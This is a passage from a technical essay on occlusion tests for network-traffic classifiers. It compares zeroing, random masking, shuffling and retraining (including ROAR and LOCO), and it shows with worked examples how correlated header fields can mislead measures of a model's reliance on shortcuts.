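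A large fall in AMI suggests that the absolute values contained information about the label that the relative values lack. But AMI also depends on how many values a field takes. Suppose the 1,000 packets come from ten connections of equal size, five for each label. The high bytes identify the connection and so predict the label perfectly, yet their AMI is only about 0.30, because H(X) is 3.3 bits and the label accounts for one of them. Suppose also that the relative field is either "small" or "large", equally often, and matches the label 90% of the time. Its AMI is about 0.53, so the transformation has raised the AMI while making the field a worse predictor. *FastAMI* lists the minimum and the average of the two entropies as alternatives to the maximum, and with the minimum the high bytes would score 1.

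The formula for AMI doesn't include the classifier, so a timestamp's AMI is the same whether a model relies on it entirely or ignores it. A fall in AMI therefore describes the data and can't measure reliance. AMI is also calculated for one field at a time, whereas a model can combine fields, and two values that each look random may predict the label together. A further problem with timestamps is that the comparison is between the sender's clock and the recorder's.

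### A partial occlusion

Relative transformation makes a small drop in accuracy harder to interpret. If accuracy falls from 95% to 94% when a model is retrained on the transformed data, the original model may never have used the starting values, or it may have used them heavily while the new model does nearly as well with payload sizes. Wang and colleagues found that relative transformation had fairly minor effects on accuracy compared with zero padding and random masking, as you would expect from a method that leaves part of the feature in place.

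Zeroing the same field for comparison helps a little. If the retrained model gets 94% with differences and 75% with zeros, the differences supplied information that the model couldn't get from the rest of the input. That information may still be unreliable, because the differences might be payload sizes that will change with the next protocol or delays from one network.

In *SEROA*, a method for training traffic classifiers that stay accurate over time, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) also apply protocol-based transformations to fields they consider unstable. They add a separate training step to suppress clues about when the traffic was recorded, which suggests they did not expect the transformations to remove all of these clues.

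## What does replacing a feature with random values do?

At least four procedures go by the name of random masking, and they hide different things:

- With random bytes, the tester fills the field with bytes that can each take any of the 256 possible values with equal probability, and draws new ones for every packet.
- With shuffling, the tester gives each example the feature's value from another, randomly chosen example. This is Breiman's permutation.
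- With consistent masking, the tester draws one random value per flow and uses it in every packet of that flow.
- With a random start, the tester replaces a field's first value in the flow and adds the true increments to the new one.

Suppose a client at 192.0.2.10 uses port 50000 to exchange three packets with a server at 198.51.100.7, port 443. The port follows the colon:

| Version | Packet | Sender | Receiver | Sequence number |
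|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 192.0.2.10:50000 | 198.51.100.7:443 | 3,000,000,000 |
| | 2 | 198.51.100.7:443 | 192.0.2.10:50000 | 1,200,000,000 |
| | 3 | 192.0.2.10:50000 | 198.51.100.7:443 | 3,000,000,517 |
| Random bytes | 1 | 87.203.14.166:61022 | 5.49.230.91:17834 | 914,203,377 |
| | 2 | 240.11.73.8:2951 | 133.190.62.217:40412 | 3,770,518,206 |
| | 3 | 19.154.201.37:33580 | 221.6.118.75:9127 | 2,045,911,630 |
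| Shuffling | 1 | 203.0.113.80:443 | 198.51.100.7:443 | 2,118,406,551 |
| | 2 | 192.0.2.23:51877 | 203.0.113.15:443 | 774,390,128 |
| | 3 | 192.0.2.10:49920 | 192.0.2.23:51877 | 3,902,657,004 |
| Consistent masking | 1 | 77.142.9.230:28411 | 161.35.208.54:50977 | 1,650,000,000 |
| | 2 | 161.35.208.54:50977 | 77.142.9.230:28411 | 410,000,000 |
| | 3 | 77.142.9.230:28411 | 161.35.208.54:50977 | 1,650,000,000 |
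| Random start | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 1,650,000,000 |
| | 2 | unchanged | unchanged | 410,000,000 |
| | 3 | unchanged | unchanged | 1,650,000,517 |

Addresses and ports have no increments, so a random starting value only makes sense for the sequence numbers. In the original, the sender and receiver swap places in packet 2, which shows that this packet travelled in the opposite direction. Consistent masking keeps this swap, while random bytes and packet-by-packet shuffling remove it.

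| Property | Random bytes | Shuffling by packet | Consistent masking | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the label | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed between flows | Destroyed for the start only |
| Link to other features | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed, apart from direction | Destroyed for the start only |
| Consistency within a flow | Destroyed | Destroyed | Kept | Kept |
| The feature's own distribution | Destroyed | Kept | Depends on the draw | Roughly kept if starts were already random |
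| Direction of travel | Destroyed | Destroyed | Kept | Kept |
| Increments | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed | Kept |

Wang and colleagues use a different procedure for each kind of field. They apply consistent masking to addresses and ports, and a random start to sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps. They randomise all other fields independently, including window size, checksum and time to live. Their "random" results for an address and a window size therefore come from different operations.

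Wickramasinghe and colleagues define randomising as replacing the relevant bytes with random hexadecimal values, which matches the random-bytes procedure. Their definition doesn't specify whether packets in the same flow share those values, so anyone repeating the test should check their published scripts.

### Consistency within a flow

Consistent masking gives a machine a new address in every flow. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for IP addresses and distinguishes it from a single anonymisation map, which replaces each real address with the same false one throughout the dataset. Such a map hides very little from a retrained model, because if 198.51.100.7 always becomes 161.35.208.54, the model can learn the label from the new address as easily as from the old one.

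Yu and colleagues also measured how much recurring addresses can help a classifier by varying the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. Raising that share from zero to 100% increased accuracy by 33 points for a simple linear classifier and 32 points for ET-BERT. When they masked the addresses, ports and other identifiers, the gain was only about 8 points.

*Towards a Privacy-preserving Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection in Data Distribution Services* (2021) tried both kinds of replacement. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled a small network's addresses and assigned them to sessions at random. The model learned very slowly and ended with an accuracy of 50–55%. In another, they shifted every address by one or more places, for example from 10.0.5.2 to 10.0.5.3. If the shift is the same throughout, this is an anonymisation map, and each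 machine is as recognisable as before.

Consistent masking can leak the label when a classifier reads single packets and packets from one flow end up in both the training and test sets. Every packet in the example contains 77.142.9.230, so a retrained model can learn this address from the training packets and recognise the flow in the test set. The random value then identifies the connection, as the leading digits of the sequence number did before. Using new random bytes in every packet avoids this problem, so the detail missing from Wickramasinghe and colleagues' definition matters for their single-packet tests.

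A classifier can gain a lot of accuracy by recognising flows. When Yu and colleagues kept one packet per flow, splitting the packets at random gave about the same accuracy as keeping flows together. When they kept all the packets, random splitting raised the score by 17.83 points on ISCXVPN, a dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic. The data still had its original fields, so these figures don't directly measure the leak from consistent masking.

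### Random starts and differences

For a classifier that sees the whole flow, a random start with true increments contains the same usable information as relative transformation. Take one sender's sequence numbers. Let S be the original start, R the new random start, and D the number of bytes sent before a given packet:

- original value = S + D
- value with a random start = R + D
- value relative to the start = D

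A classifier can subtract the first value from the later ones to recover every D. (The sums wrap around, as sequence numbers do.) The only other thing it gets is R, which is independent of the label and of everything else in the flow. With Y for the label and I for mutual information, this means that

I(R, D; Y) = I(D; Y)

The best possible classifier would be equally accurate on both versions, even if the original start, S, predicts the label, because neither version contains S. If S carries no information about the label, even in combination with the rest of the flow, the original values contain the same usable information as both versions.

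Any gap in accuracy between the two occlusions therefore comes from noise and from how each one represents the information. With a random start, the classifier must compute the size of packet 1 by subtracting 62 59 00 80 from 62 59 02 85. With relative transformation, it receives the result, 00 00 02 05, as input. A decision tree compares one value at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate subtraction, and only with many splits. A neural network can learn to subtract but may need many examples.

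Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They applied both the random start and relative transformation to timestamps and to sequence and acknowledgment numbers, on six datasets, using a decision tree and a pretrained neural network called NetMamba. Each occlusion gave the higher accuracy in 12 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gap was 2.7 points, or about four flows, on a dataset with only 150 flows in each test set. This support is weak, though, because the IP header also contains each packet's length, so the classifiers may not have needed the increments.

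A random start and relative transformation are not equivalent for a classifier that reads single packets. Such a classifier can't subtract one packet's number from another's, so the random start R hides the difference D, whereas relative transformation writes D into the packet. The tester also has to give each side its own random start and shift the other side's acknowledgment numbers by the same amount so that they still match. Adding the same random number to both sides' sequence numbers would preserve the gap of 1.8 billion between their starts, which identifies the connection.

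### Noise in the fill

Random values can cause errors of their own, in addition to those from losing the feature. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, study a linear model that predicts a number, fitted by least squares. They show that shuffling feature j raises the model's total squared error, on average over all shuffles, by

2 β² Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where β is the feature's weight, xᵢⱼ its value in example i, and x̄ⱼ its mean. Replacing the feature with its mean would give the same expression without the 2. So in this model, half of the increase in loss comes from losing the feature and half from the randomness of the replacement. For a window size with a standard deviation of 10,000 and a weight of 0.001, the mean adds 100 to the average squared error and shuffling adds 200. Accuracy doesn't follow such a simple rule, but a random value can push an input over the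 decision threshold in the same way.

The distribution of the random values matters as well. The malware tree from the section on zeros, which flags window sizes below 1,000 and otherwise goes by packet length, lost 45 points of accuracy with zeros and 6 with 65,535. Here are the averages for two random fills:

| Window size in the test data | Correct out of 1,000, on average | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
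| Random bytes | 884 | 6.6 points |
| Shuffled real values | 773 | 17.7 points |

Random two-byte values fall below 1,000 only 1.5% of the time, so random bytes have almost the same effect as filling the field with 65,535. Shuffling gives a small window to 30% of flows, the same share as in the original data, and the tree labels all these flows as malware.

Random bytes also produce values that never occur in training. The address 240.11.73.8 in the example comes from a reserved block that the public internet doesn't use. Computers usually start the time to live at 64, 128 or 255, so recorded values tend to lie just below these numbers. A random byte, however, is as likely to be 190 as 60. As with zero padding, the result therefore depends partly on how the model treats unfamiliar values.

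Shuffled values have the opposite problem, because they may match values from training and lead the model to a wrong prediction. A classifier might identify ten equally common apps perfectly by server address, and fall back on packet sizes, with 80% accuracy, when the address wasn't in its training data. Random bytes nearly always produce a new address, so accuracy drops to about 80%. Shuffling supplies an address from training that belongs to a random app, so accuracy drops to about 10%. Shuffling therefore shows that the classifier relies on the address over packet sizes, while random bytes measure how well it does without a usable address.

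### Variation between draws

Accuracy varies with the random values drawn. Each shuffle of the window sizes assigns the 300 small values to a different set of flows, so the malware tree's drop in accuracy varies around its average of 17.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With only 100 test flows in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be about 2.9 points, and a single shuffle could easily give a drop of 15 or 20 points.

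Averaging over several draws divides this variation by the square root of the number of draws, so ten shuffles would bring 2.9 points down to 0.9. In a fixed-model test, this takes little extra compute because the tester only has to run the same model again. Hooker and Mentch note that Fisher and colleagues considered averaging over all possible shuffles. In a retrained test, every repeat requires training another model, whose accuracy also depends on random choices during training.

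The variation from these other sources can be large. Yu and colleagues repeated most of their experiments on fields and data splits with five random seeds. When they split the flows at random, NetMamba's score on ISCXVPN had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. A comparison of occlusions therefore needs an interval that accounts for variation from the choice of test flows, the training and the random fill. Wang and colleagues average over three samples of flows but don't give intervals, so a one-point difference between their results for zeros and random values could easily be due to chance.

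Another problem is that a model retrained on random values can overfit them, learning details of the training examples that don't recur. If each of 800 training flows has its own random address, a large decision tree can use the addresses to classify these flows perfectly, but those rules won't help with the test flows. The tree can't do this with a column of zeros, because every flow has the same value. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained YaTC, it did worse with random bytes in the encrypted payload than with constant ones. One remedy is to draw new random values on every pass through the training data, so that the model can't memorise them.

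Before retraining a model, Hooker and Mentch prefer to shuffle a feature rather than delete it, because shuffling keeps the number of inputs the same. This makes the new model easier to compare statistically with the original.

### The case for random values

Random masking replaces a feature with many different random values and averages the results, so the test doesn't depend on the model's output for one particular number. A fixed value such as zero can have a meaning of its own, for example in a window size or at the end of a packet.

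Shuffling also keeps each value realistic, because it comes from a real example, although its combination with the other features may not be realistic. It preserves the feature's overall distribution, as Fisher and colleagues require, without the tester having to estimate it.

When a trained model is tested without retraining, randomizing the starting sequence number has a similar advantage over relative transformation. The model receives sequence numbers that look like those of any other connection, whereas relative transformation fills their high bytes with zeros, which were rare there in its training data.

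## Should the model be retrained after the occlusion?

A tester can avoid much of the trouble with unfamiliar fills by training a new model on the occluded data, since the zeros or random values are then present throughout training. But the test then measures the accuracy of the new model rather than the original.

In a fixed-model test, the tester:

1. trains a model f on the original training data and measures its accuracy on the test data
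2. alters the feature in the test data only
3. runs f on the altered test data.

In a retrained test, the tester:

1. trains and measures f in the same way
2. alters the feature in both the training data and the test data
3. trains a new model g, of the same type, on the altered training data
4. runs g on the altered test data.

The fixed-model drop is the accuracy drop as first defined, Acc(f; X, Y) − Acc(f; m(X), Y), where m alters the feature. The retrained drop has g in place of f in the second term:

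retrained drop = Acc(f; X, Y) − Acc(g; m(X), Y)

The drop in accuracy without retraining estimates how much this particular model's accuracy depends on the feature, while the drop after retraining estimates how much accuracy a model of this type must lose when trained without the feature.

### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and two features, A and B, that are always equal and each determine the label exactly. For example, A might be the server's address and B the SNI in a recording of two apps, where each app contacts only its own server.

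A model that uses only A is 100% accurate. If the tester replaces A with random values, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. If the tester trains a new model on data with A randomised, the new model learns to use B and is 100% accurate. Accuracy drops by 50 points for the fixed model and by zero with retraining, and both measurements are correct.

| Original model | Original model's accuracy with A randomised | New model's accuracy with A randomised |
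|---|---|---|
| Reads only A | 50% | 100% |
| Reads only B | 100% | 100% |
| Reads both, and guesses if they disagree | 75% | 100% |

The last column is the same in every row because the original model isn't used to train the new one. The original model affects the retrained drop only through its accuracy on the original inputs, so two models with the same accuracy on those inputs get the same retrained drop, apart from chance, whatever features they use.

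This matters when the copies no longer carry the same information. If both apps move to new servers but keep their names, a model that relies only on A fails, while one that relies only on B keeps working. A tester who retrains after the occlusion can't tell which of these models is in use.

The two drops are connected:

fixed-model drop = retrained drop + [Acc(g; m(X), Y) − Acc(f; m(X), Y)]

The part in brackets is the accuracy that retraining recovers. Some of it may come from learning to use a substitute, such as B, and some from adapting to the fill. The subtraction can't separate the two. For the model that uses only A, all of the recovery comes from substitution, because the random values of A also appeared in its training data and the model doesn't use B before retraining.

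### Reliance in one model and in many

Fisher and colleagues define model reliance, MR(f), as the loss with the feature scrambled divided by the original loss. It is a fixed-model measure. The ratio is undefined for a perfect model, whose original loss is zero, so suppose that A and B are still identical but match the label only 95% of the time. Scrambling A raises the error of the model that uses only A from 5% to 50%, a ratio of 10. The error of the model that uses only B stays at 5%, a ratio of 1.

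They also defined a range, called model class reliance, over all the models in a chosen family that are about as accurate as a good reference model:

from min MR(f) to max MR(f), over all f with loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε

Here ε is the extra loss the analyst will accept. In the example, with ε at zero, the range runs from 1 to 10, so the analyst can't tell from a model's 95% accuracy alone whether it uses A. A range of 6 to 10 would be more informative, because every model in the family that was this accurate would have to rely on A. Finding the two ends of the range is difficult because the analyst has to search the whole family, which is much harder for neural networks than for linear models.

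Statisticians call the usual retrained version leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), a covariate being a feature. Hooker and Mentch, who credit its general form to Lei and colleagues (2018), describe it as the increase in loss when a new model learns without feature j:

LOCO(j) = loss of the model trained without j − loss of the model trained with j

LOCO deletes the feature, so it needs no replacement value. Deletion is easy in a table of numbers but awkward for a traffic classifier that reads raw bytes, because removing the two bytes of the window size would move every later field forward by two positions.

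Tests with and without retraining can disagree on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. When they shuffled temperature, it ranked as important if they kept the same forest but as quite unimportant if they trained a new one. Other features, such as the season, probably give a new forest much of the same information.

### Remove and retrain

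The best-known retraining test for images is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They wanted to compare attribution methods without the usual risk that accuracy falls because of the holes in the photographs rather than the information lost with the pixels.

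To see how large this effect could be, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour:

| Network and photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, intact photographs | 76.68% |
| Original network, 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| New networks, 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points, so the remaining tenth of the pixels contains most of the information a network needs. But the new networks may have learned to classify photographs in a different way, so the result doesn't show that the original network made little use of the other nine tenths. Hooker and colleagues were careful to write only that a steep fall without retraining "might" come from the change in the data.

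The ROAR study ranked the pixels of every training and test photograph with each of 18 attribution methods. It then replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour and trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If accuracy fell steeply, the method had found pixels that were hard to do without. The study used three collections of photographs and also ran a companion test that kept the top pixels and removed the rest, for a total of 540 altered datasets and 2,700 networks.

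Three widely used attribution methods seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained, but after retraining they did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

They also built a small artificial dataset to show why retraining is needed, but the result can be interpreted another way. All 16 features contained the same random noise in different amounts, and four also contained a weak signal that determined the label. The researchers fitted a linear model and then removed features, starting with the 12 that lacked the signal. Accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, but if they did, it stayed level until they began removing the four features with the signal.

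Hooker and colleagues count the first result as an error because it makes a worthless ranking look good, but it seems right as a measure of reliance. A linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four, so its predictions depend on the 12. A new model doesn't need them, because the other four each contain signal and noise in different proportions, which is enough to cancel the noise.

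### The objection to retraining

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution method ranked pixels for the original network, not the retrained one. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the network didn't use those pixels or other pixels contain the same information. They hoped to detect such redundancy by removing more and more pixels until accuracy fell sharply.

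For learning algorithms that explicitly select features, they also recommend first masking any inputs that the original model is known to ignore, so the new model can't start using them. In the two-copies example, this means masking B before randomising A. The new model's accuracy would then fall to 50%, like the original's. This precaution works for a small decision tree, because the features it uses are easy to list, but there is no such list for a neural network.

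Later work has made ROAR look less reliable for ranking attribution methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) compares removing scattered pixels with removing a single random rectangle. Neither method uses a model to choose the pixels. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% with half of each picture removed as scattered pixels and 28% with half removed as a rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered holes are easier to fill in.

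ROAR therefore favours attribution methods that mark compact areas. When Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps, which makes the marked areas more compact, the average ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Scores also improved in 78 of 81 comparisons on a later version of the test, which Rong and colleagues designed to reduce the information leaked by the shape of the holes. Yet blurring a map without using the model can't add information about the model, because processing a message can't increase what it reveals about its source (the data processing inequality).

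Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better score while losing all its information about the model. Suppose two features are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. One attribution map correctly marks the feature the model uses. Half of the time this is the second feature, and removing it leaves the label in the data. Another map always marks the first feature, whatever the model uses. It gets a better ROAR score because removing the first feature always removes the label information.

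They recommend against ranking attribution methods by ROAR scores alone and suggest also reporting how smooth each method's maps are, but they don't advise researchers to abandon ROAR. The shape of the holes matters less for a header field, since the tester occludes the same bytes in every packet. The coin-flip example also applies to header fields, because retrained accuracy reflects how much the altered data reveals about the label, not which part of the data the original model used.

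### Which test did the traffic studies use?

Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained ET-BERT and YaTC after the occlusion. Both classifiers are normally pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled traffic, then fine-tuned on labelled examples. The description of the occlusions doesn't specify whether the researchers repeated the pretraining.

Wang and colleagues are less explicit about retraining. They pretrained NetMamba on six public datasets, kept or discarded header fields according to the occlusion, and limited the number of datasets to reduce the fine-tuning required. This most likely means they pretrained once and then fine-tuned a separate copy on each altered dataset. The results fit this reading. For example, their decision tree stayed above 95% accuracy on one dataset with random addresses and ports, which would be surprising if it had learned to use the original ones and never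 trained on the altered data.

Fine-tuning on altered data differs somewhat from ROAR's training from scratch, because a network pretrained with the original fields present may retain something about how they relate to other fields. Wang and colleagues also used two of their six pretraining datasets, ISCXVPN2016 and USTC-TFC2016, in the occlusion tests, so the network may have already processed some of the same flows with their original values.

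Wang and colleagues nevertheless infer from the accuracy drops that the models partly relied on shortcut features before the occlusion. Wickramasinghe and colleagues likewise conclude from a drop of five or six points that their models rely on fields such as sequence numbers.

The second conclusion has another problem. Wickramasinghe and colleagues noticed that addresses and ports can prevent a model from learning other features, so they randomised the addresses and ports first and used the resulting accuracy as the baseline for later occlusions. The drop for sequence numbers is therefore the difference in accuracy between a model trained without usable addresses and ports and one that also lacked usable sequence numbers and a few similar fields. This comparison leaves out the model trained on the complete headers, which may have ignored sequence numbers because the addresses were enough.

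### What would show that the original model relied on a field?

A drop in accuracy after retraining is indirect evidence that the original model used the occluded field. If the original model ignored the field, it would be just as accurate on the altered data, and retraining could produce that same model again. So if the retrained model does worse, either the original model used the field or retraining did not produce a model as good.

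Training doesn't always find the best model available. The retrained model may overfit the random values, or the training settings may suit the original data better. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy rise under several occlusions. Since a model with all the fields can always ignore one, a real rise means that the original training run hadn't found the best model either.

The tester can check which explanation is right by running the original model on the altered test data, which is the fixed-model test, though that drop may come partly from the fill. The two results together narrow down the explanations:

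| Fixed-model drop | Retrained drop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The model uses the field, and other inputs can't fully replace it |
| Large | Small | The model uses the field although other inputs could replace it, or the fill causes errors of its own |
| Small | Large | The new training run went badly, since the original model does well on the same altered data |
| Small | Small | Neither test has found a sign that accuracy depends on the field |

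The second row, for the model that reads only A, is the hardest to interpret. Repeating the fixed-model test with shuffled real values and with a constant helps. If the drop is large under one fill and small under the other, as with the malware tree, the fill may cause much of it. If the drop is similar under both, reliance becomes the more likely explanation. Both traffic studies report only retrained accuracies, which don't allow this comparison, so their evidence doesn't establish that the original model relied on the occluded field.

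### Cost and choice of test

If a tester tries 12 header fields with three fills each and repeats everything five times, a fixed-model test requires running the existing model through the test data 180 times, while a retrained test requires 180 new training runs.

The computation needed for retraining limits what researchers can do. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to compare eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs for each combination, or 120 training runs in total. It used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much training. Wickramasinghe and colleagues give the computation required as one reason for using only ten classes from each dataset.

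An audit of a deployed model should start with the fixed-model test, because the auditor wants to know how this model will behave if an address changes or a field disappears. Retraining shows whether another model could learn to cope, which doesn't answer that question. The fixed-model test also requires only labelled data and a way to run the model, whereas retraining requires the training data and the developer's training procedure, which an outside auditor may not have. The auditor should use several fills and measure both the drop in accuracy and the number of predictions that change.

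The retrained test is better for choosing a new classifier's inputs. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution methods for images, makes a similar distinction, describing fixed-model scores as measuring a particular model and ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. A developer who is thinking of leaving out port numbers will have to train a model without them anyway, and needs to know how accurate that model is. If it is as accurate as before, the developer can leave out the ports, at least for this dataset.

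If the final classifier will be pretrained without the ports, the developer should pretrain without them for this test too, and repeat the training with several random seeds. After removing one field, the developer also has to test the remaining fields again. In the two-copies example, removing either A or B alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but a developer who removes both because each looked dispensable reduces accuracy to chance.

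## How do correlated features mislead the test?

With two copies of a shortcut, the retraining test missed a model's reliance on one of them, but the fixed-model test found it. With three copies, both tests can miss the shortcut completely.

### False reassurance

Suppose a recording covers two equally common apps, and each app always uses its own server address, port and SNI, so any one of these fields determines the label. A model counts each field as a vote for one app and picks the app with at least two votes. This model is 100% accurate and uses only shortcuts.

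The tester now shuffles some of the fields independently, so each shuffled field is equally likely to vote for either app. If only the address is shuffled, the port and the SNI outvote it whenever it is wrong. If two fields are shuffled, the model makes a mistake only when both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. If all three are shuffled, the model is right half the time, the same as chance.

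| Fields randomised | Accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 100% | 0 points |
| Any two | 75% | 25 points |
| All three | 50% | 50 points |

A tester who hides one field at a time measures zero effect for all three. Each result is correct, because no prediction changes when that field alone is random, but together they don't show that the model doesn't rely on addresses, ports or names. Counting changed predictions doesn't help, because none change. A different fill doesn't help either, because the other two fields still give correct votes whatever value replaces the hidden one. With five copies, even hiding two at a time would have no effect. Retraining is less sensitive still, because the new model is 100% accurate as long as one copy remains.

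A random forest can spread its reliance across correlated features without being designed to. At each split, a tree chooses from a random selection of features, so if three features are equally good, about a third of the trees may use each one. Randomising one feature then leaves two thirds of the trees voting correctly. Many neural networks train with a penalty on the sum of their squared weights, which also favours spreading weight across correlated features. If three features are identical, a weight of 1 on one of them has a penalty of 1, while weights of ⅓ on all three give the same output with a penalty of ⅓.

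Traffic data contains a lot of this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ranked header fields by their association with the label, source and destination addresses and ports were consistently near the top for VPN detection, malware detection and app classification.

### Four answers for one feature

Copies are an extreme case. For features that are strongly correlated but not identical, the result depends on how the tester hides them.

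Suppose the model predicts a number, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where X1 and X2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model has learned the rule exactly and predicts X1 + X2. The tester hides X1 and measures how much the average squared error rises. One way to hide X1 is conditional masking, which replaces a feature with a random draw from its distribution given the other features, so that the altered input stays plausible. Here that means drawing a new X1 from the values that normally occur with the same X2.

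If the replacement is X1′, the prediction changes by X1′ − X1. The noise is unrelated to this change, so for a fixed model the squared error rises by the average of (X1 − X1′)².

- **Zeros:** X1′ is 0, so the rise is the average of X1², which is 1.
- **Shuffling:** X1′ is unrelated to X1 and has the same variance, so the rise is 1 + 1 = 2.
- **Conditional masking:** Given X2, both X1 and X1′ vary independently around 0.9 × X2 with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the rise is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38.
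- **Retraining:** The new model estimates X1 as 0.9 × X2 and predicts 1.9 × X2, so the rise is the part of X1 that it can't recover, 0.19.

The same steps work for any correlation:

| Correlation | Zeros | Shuffling | Conditional masking | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between X1 and X2 doesn't affect the result of replacing X1 with zeros or shuffling it. The results of conditional masking and of retraining without X1 shrink to zero as X2 becomes a better substitute for X1. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for linear models fitted by least squares, conditional masking always raises the error about twice as much as deleting the feature and refitting.

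The small error increases from removing one feature at a time can badly understate the importance of the pair. A model retrained with both features removed can only predict the mean, which raises the squared error by the variance of X1 + X2, or 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8. The increases from removing each feature alone and retraining add up to 0.38, a tenth of that. Similarly, hiding several header fields together can reduce a traffic classifier's accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from hiding each field alone.

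Statisticians disagree about which number is right, mostly because they want to measure different things. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional masking can substantially underestimate a feature's importance when correlation is high. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, treat the conditional value as the ground truth because they want to measure the information that a feature has and the others lack. The model's weight on X1 is 1 at every correlation, so zeroing and shuffling more accurately measure how much a given model relies on a feature. They are less reliable when the model isn't linear.

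### False alarms

A drop can also be too large, even in the linear example. If the correlation is −0.9, zeroing X1 still raises the squared error by 1. But X1 and X2 now mostly cancel, so the variance of their sum is only 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and zeroing both would raise the error by only 0.2. The model needs X1 to offset X2, but a tester who zeroed only X1 would greatly overestimate how much it helps the model predict Y.

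The more common cause is that shuffling creates off-distribution inputs. In Hooker and Mentch's example, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses gender produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. In network traffic, shuffling the length field of the IP header would produce packets with a stated length of 40 bytes and a 1,400-byte payload. The model's errors on such inputs add to the drop.

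Hooker and Mentch, who were joined by Zhou for the version published in 2021, tested how much this matters on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and computed

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5·X7 + 0.8·X8 + 1.2·X9 + 1.5·X10 + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features were independent except X1 and X2, whose correlation they set to 0 or 0.9. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network with 20 hidden units on 2,000 examples, shuffled each feature in turn, and ranked the features by the increase in loss. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

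X1 to X5 have equal weights, so they should tie. With a correlation of 0, all three models gave the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still did, but the forest and the neural network ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, and often above X9, which has a larger weight. The error therefore required both correlated features and a flexible model.

More data helped only partly. In a second experiment, they lowered the weights of X1 and X2 to 0.8 and varied the number of examples from 100 to 5,000. When the correlation was weak, the error disappeared in the larger datasets. When it was strong, the average rank of X1 and X2, counting from the least important feature, moved closer to the correct value of 4 as the data grew but never fell below 5.

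### Why the models go wrong

They attribute the problem to extrapolation, which means making predictions in regions with little or no training data. They illustrate it with a simpler case in which Y = X1 + noise, so X2 has no effect on Y, but the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.9. On a plot of X1 against X2, the training examples lie close to the diagonal. Shuffling X2 scatters the test examples over the whole square, including the two empty corners.

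Suppose X1 and X2 are both 0.9 in a test example, so Y is about 0.9, and shuffling changes X2 to 0.1. A tree that splits only on X1 still predicts about 0.9. But X2 was almost as good a predictor in the training data, so some trees split on X2 instead. These trees group the example with the training examples that had a low X2. Nearly all of those had a low X1 too, so these trees predict about 0.1. If half the trees do this, the forest predicts about 0.5, and X2 looks important although it has no effect on Y.

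This doesn't fully explain why X1 and X2 both rose in the ten-feature experiment. Hooker and Mentch suggest that two correlated features with similar effects also give a stronger combined signal, so the trees split on them more often and model their effect more accurately.

Neural networks fail in a different way, by making erratic predictions where there is no data. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks in the two-feature case, the predictions varied much more between networks in the empty corners than near the diagonal. A shuffled test picks up these erratic predictions, which have little to do with how the network treats real data.

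Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature experiment and found the same inflation for the random forest but not for the neural network. The network's average squared error was about 0.01, equal to the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear rule almost perfectly and was unlikely to fail in the corners. The forest's error was 0.12. They also calculated how large the increase in loss should be with conditional masking. For X1, the correlation lowers it from 0.1667 to 0.0332, which puts X1 below X7, a feature with half its weight. By that standard, the forest's scores for X1 and X2 were even further off than Hooker and Mentch's comparison with the weights suggests.

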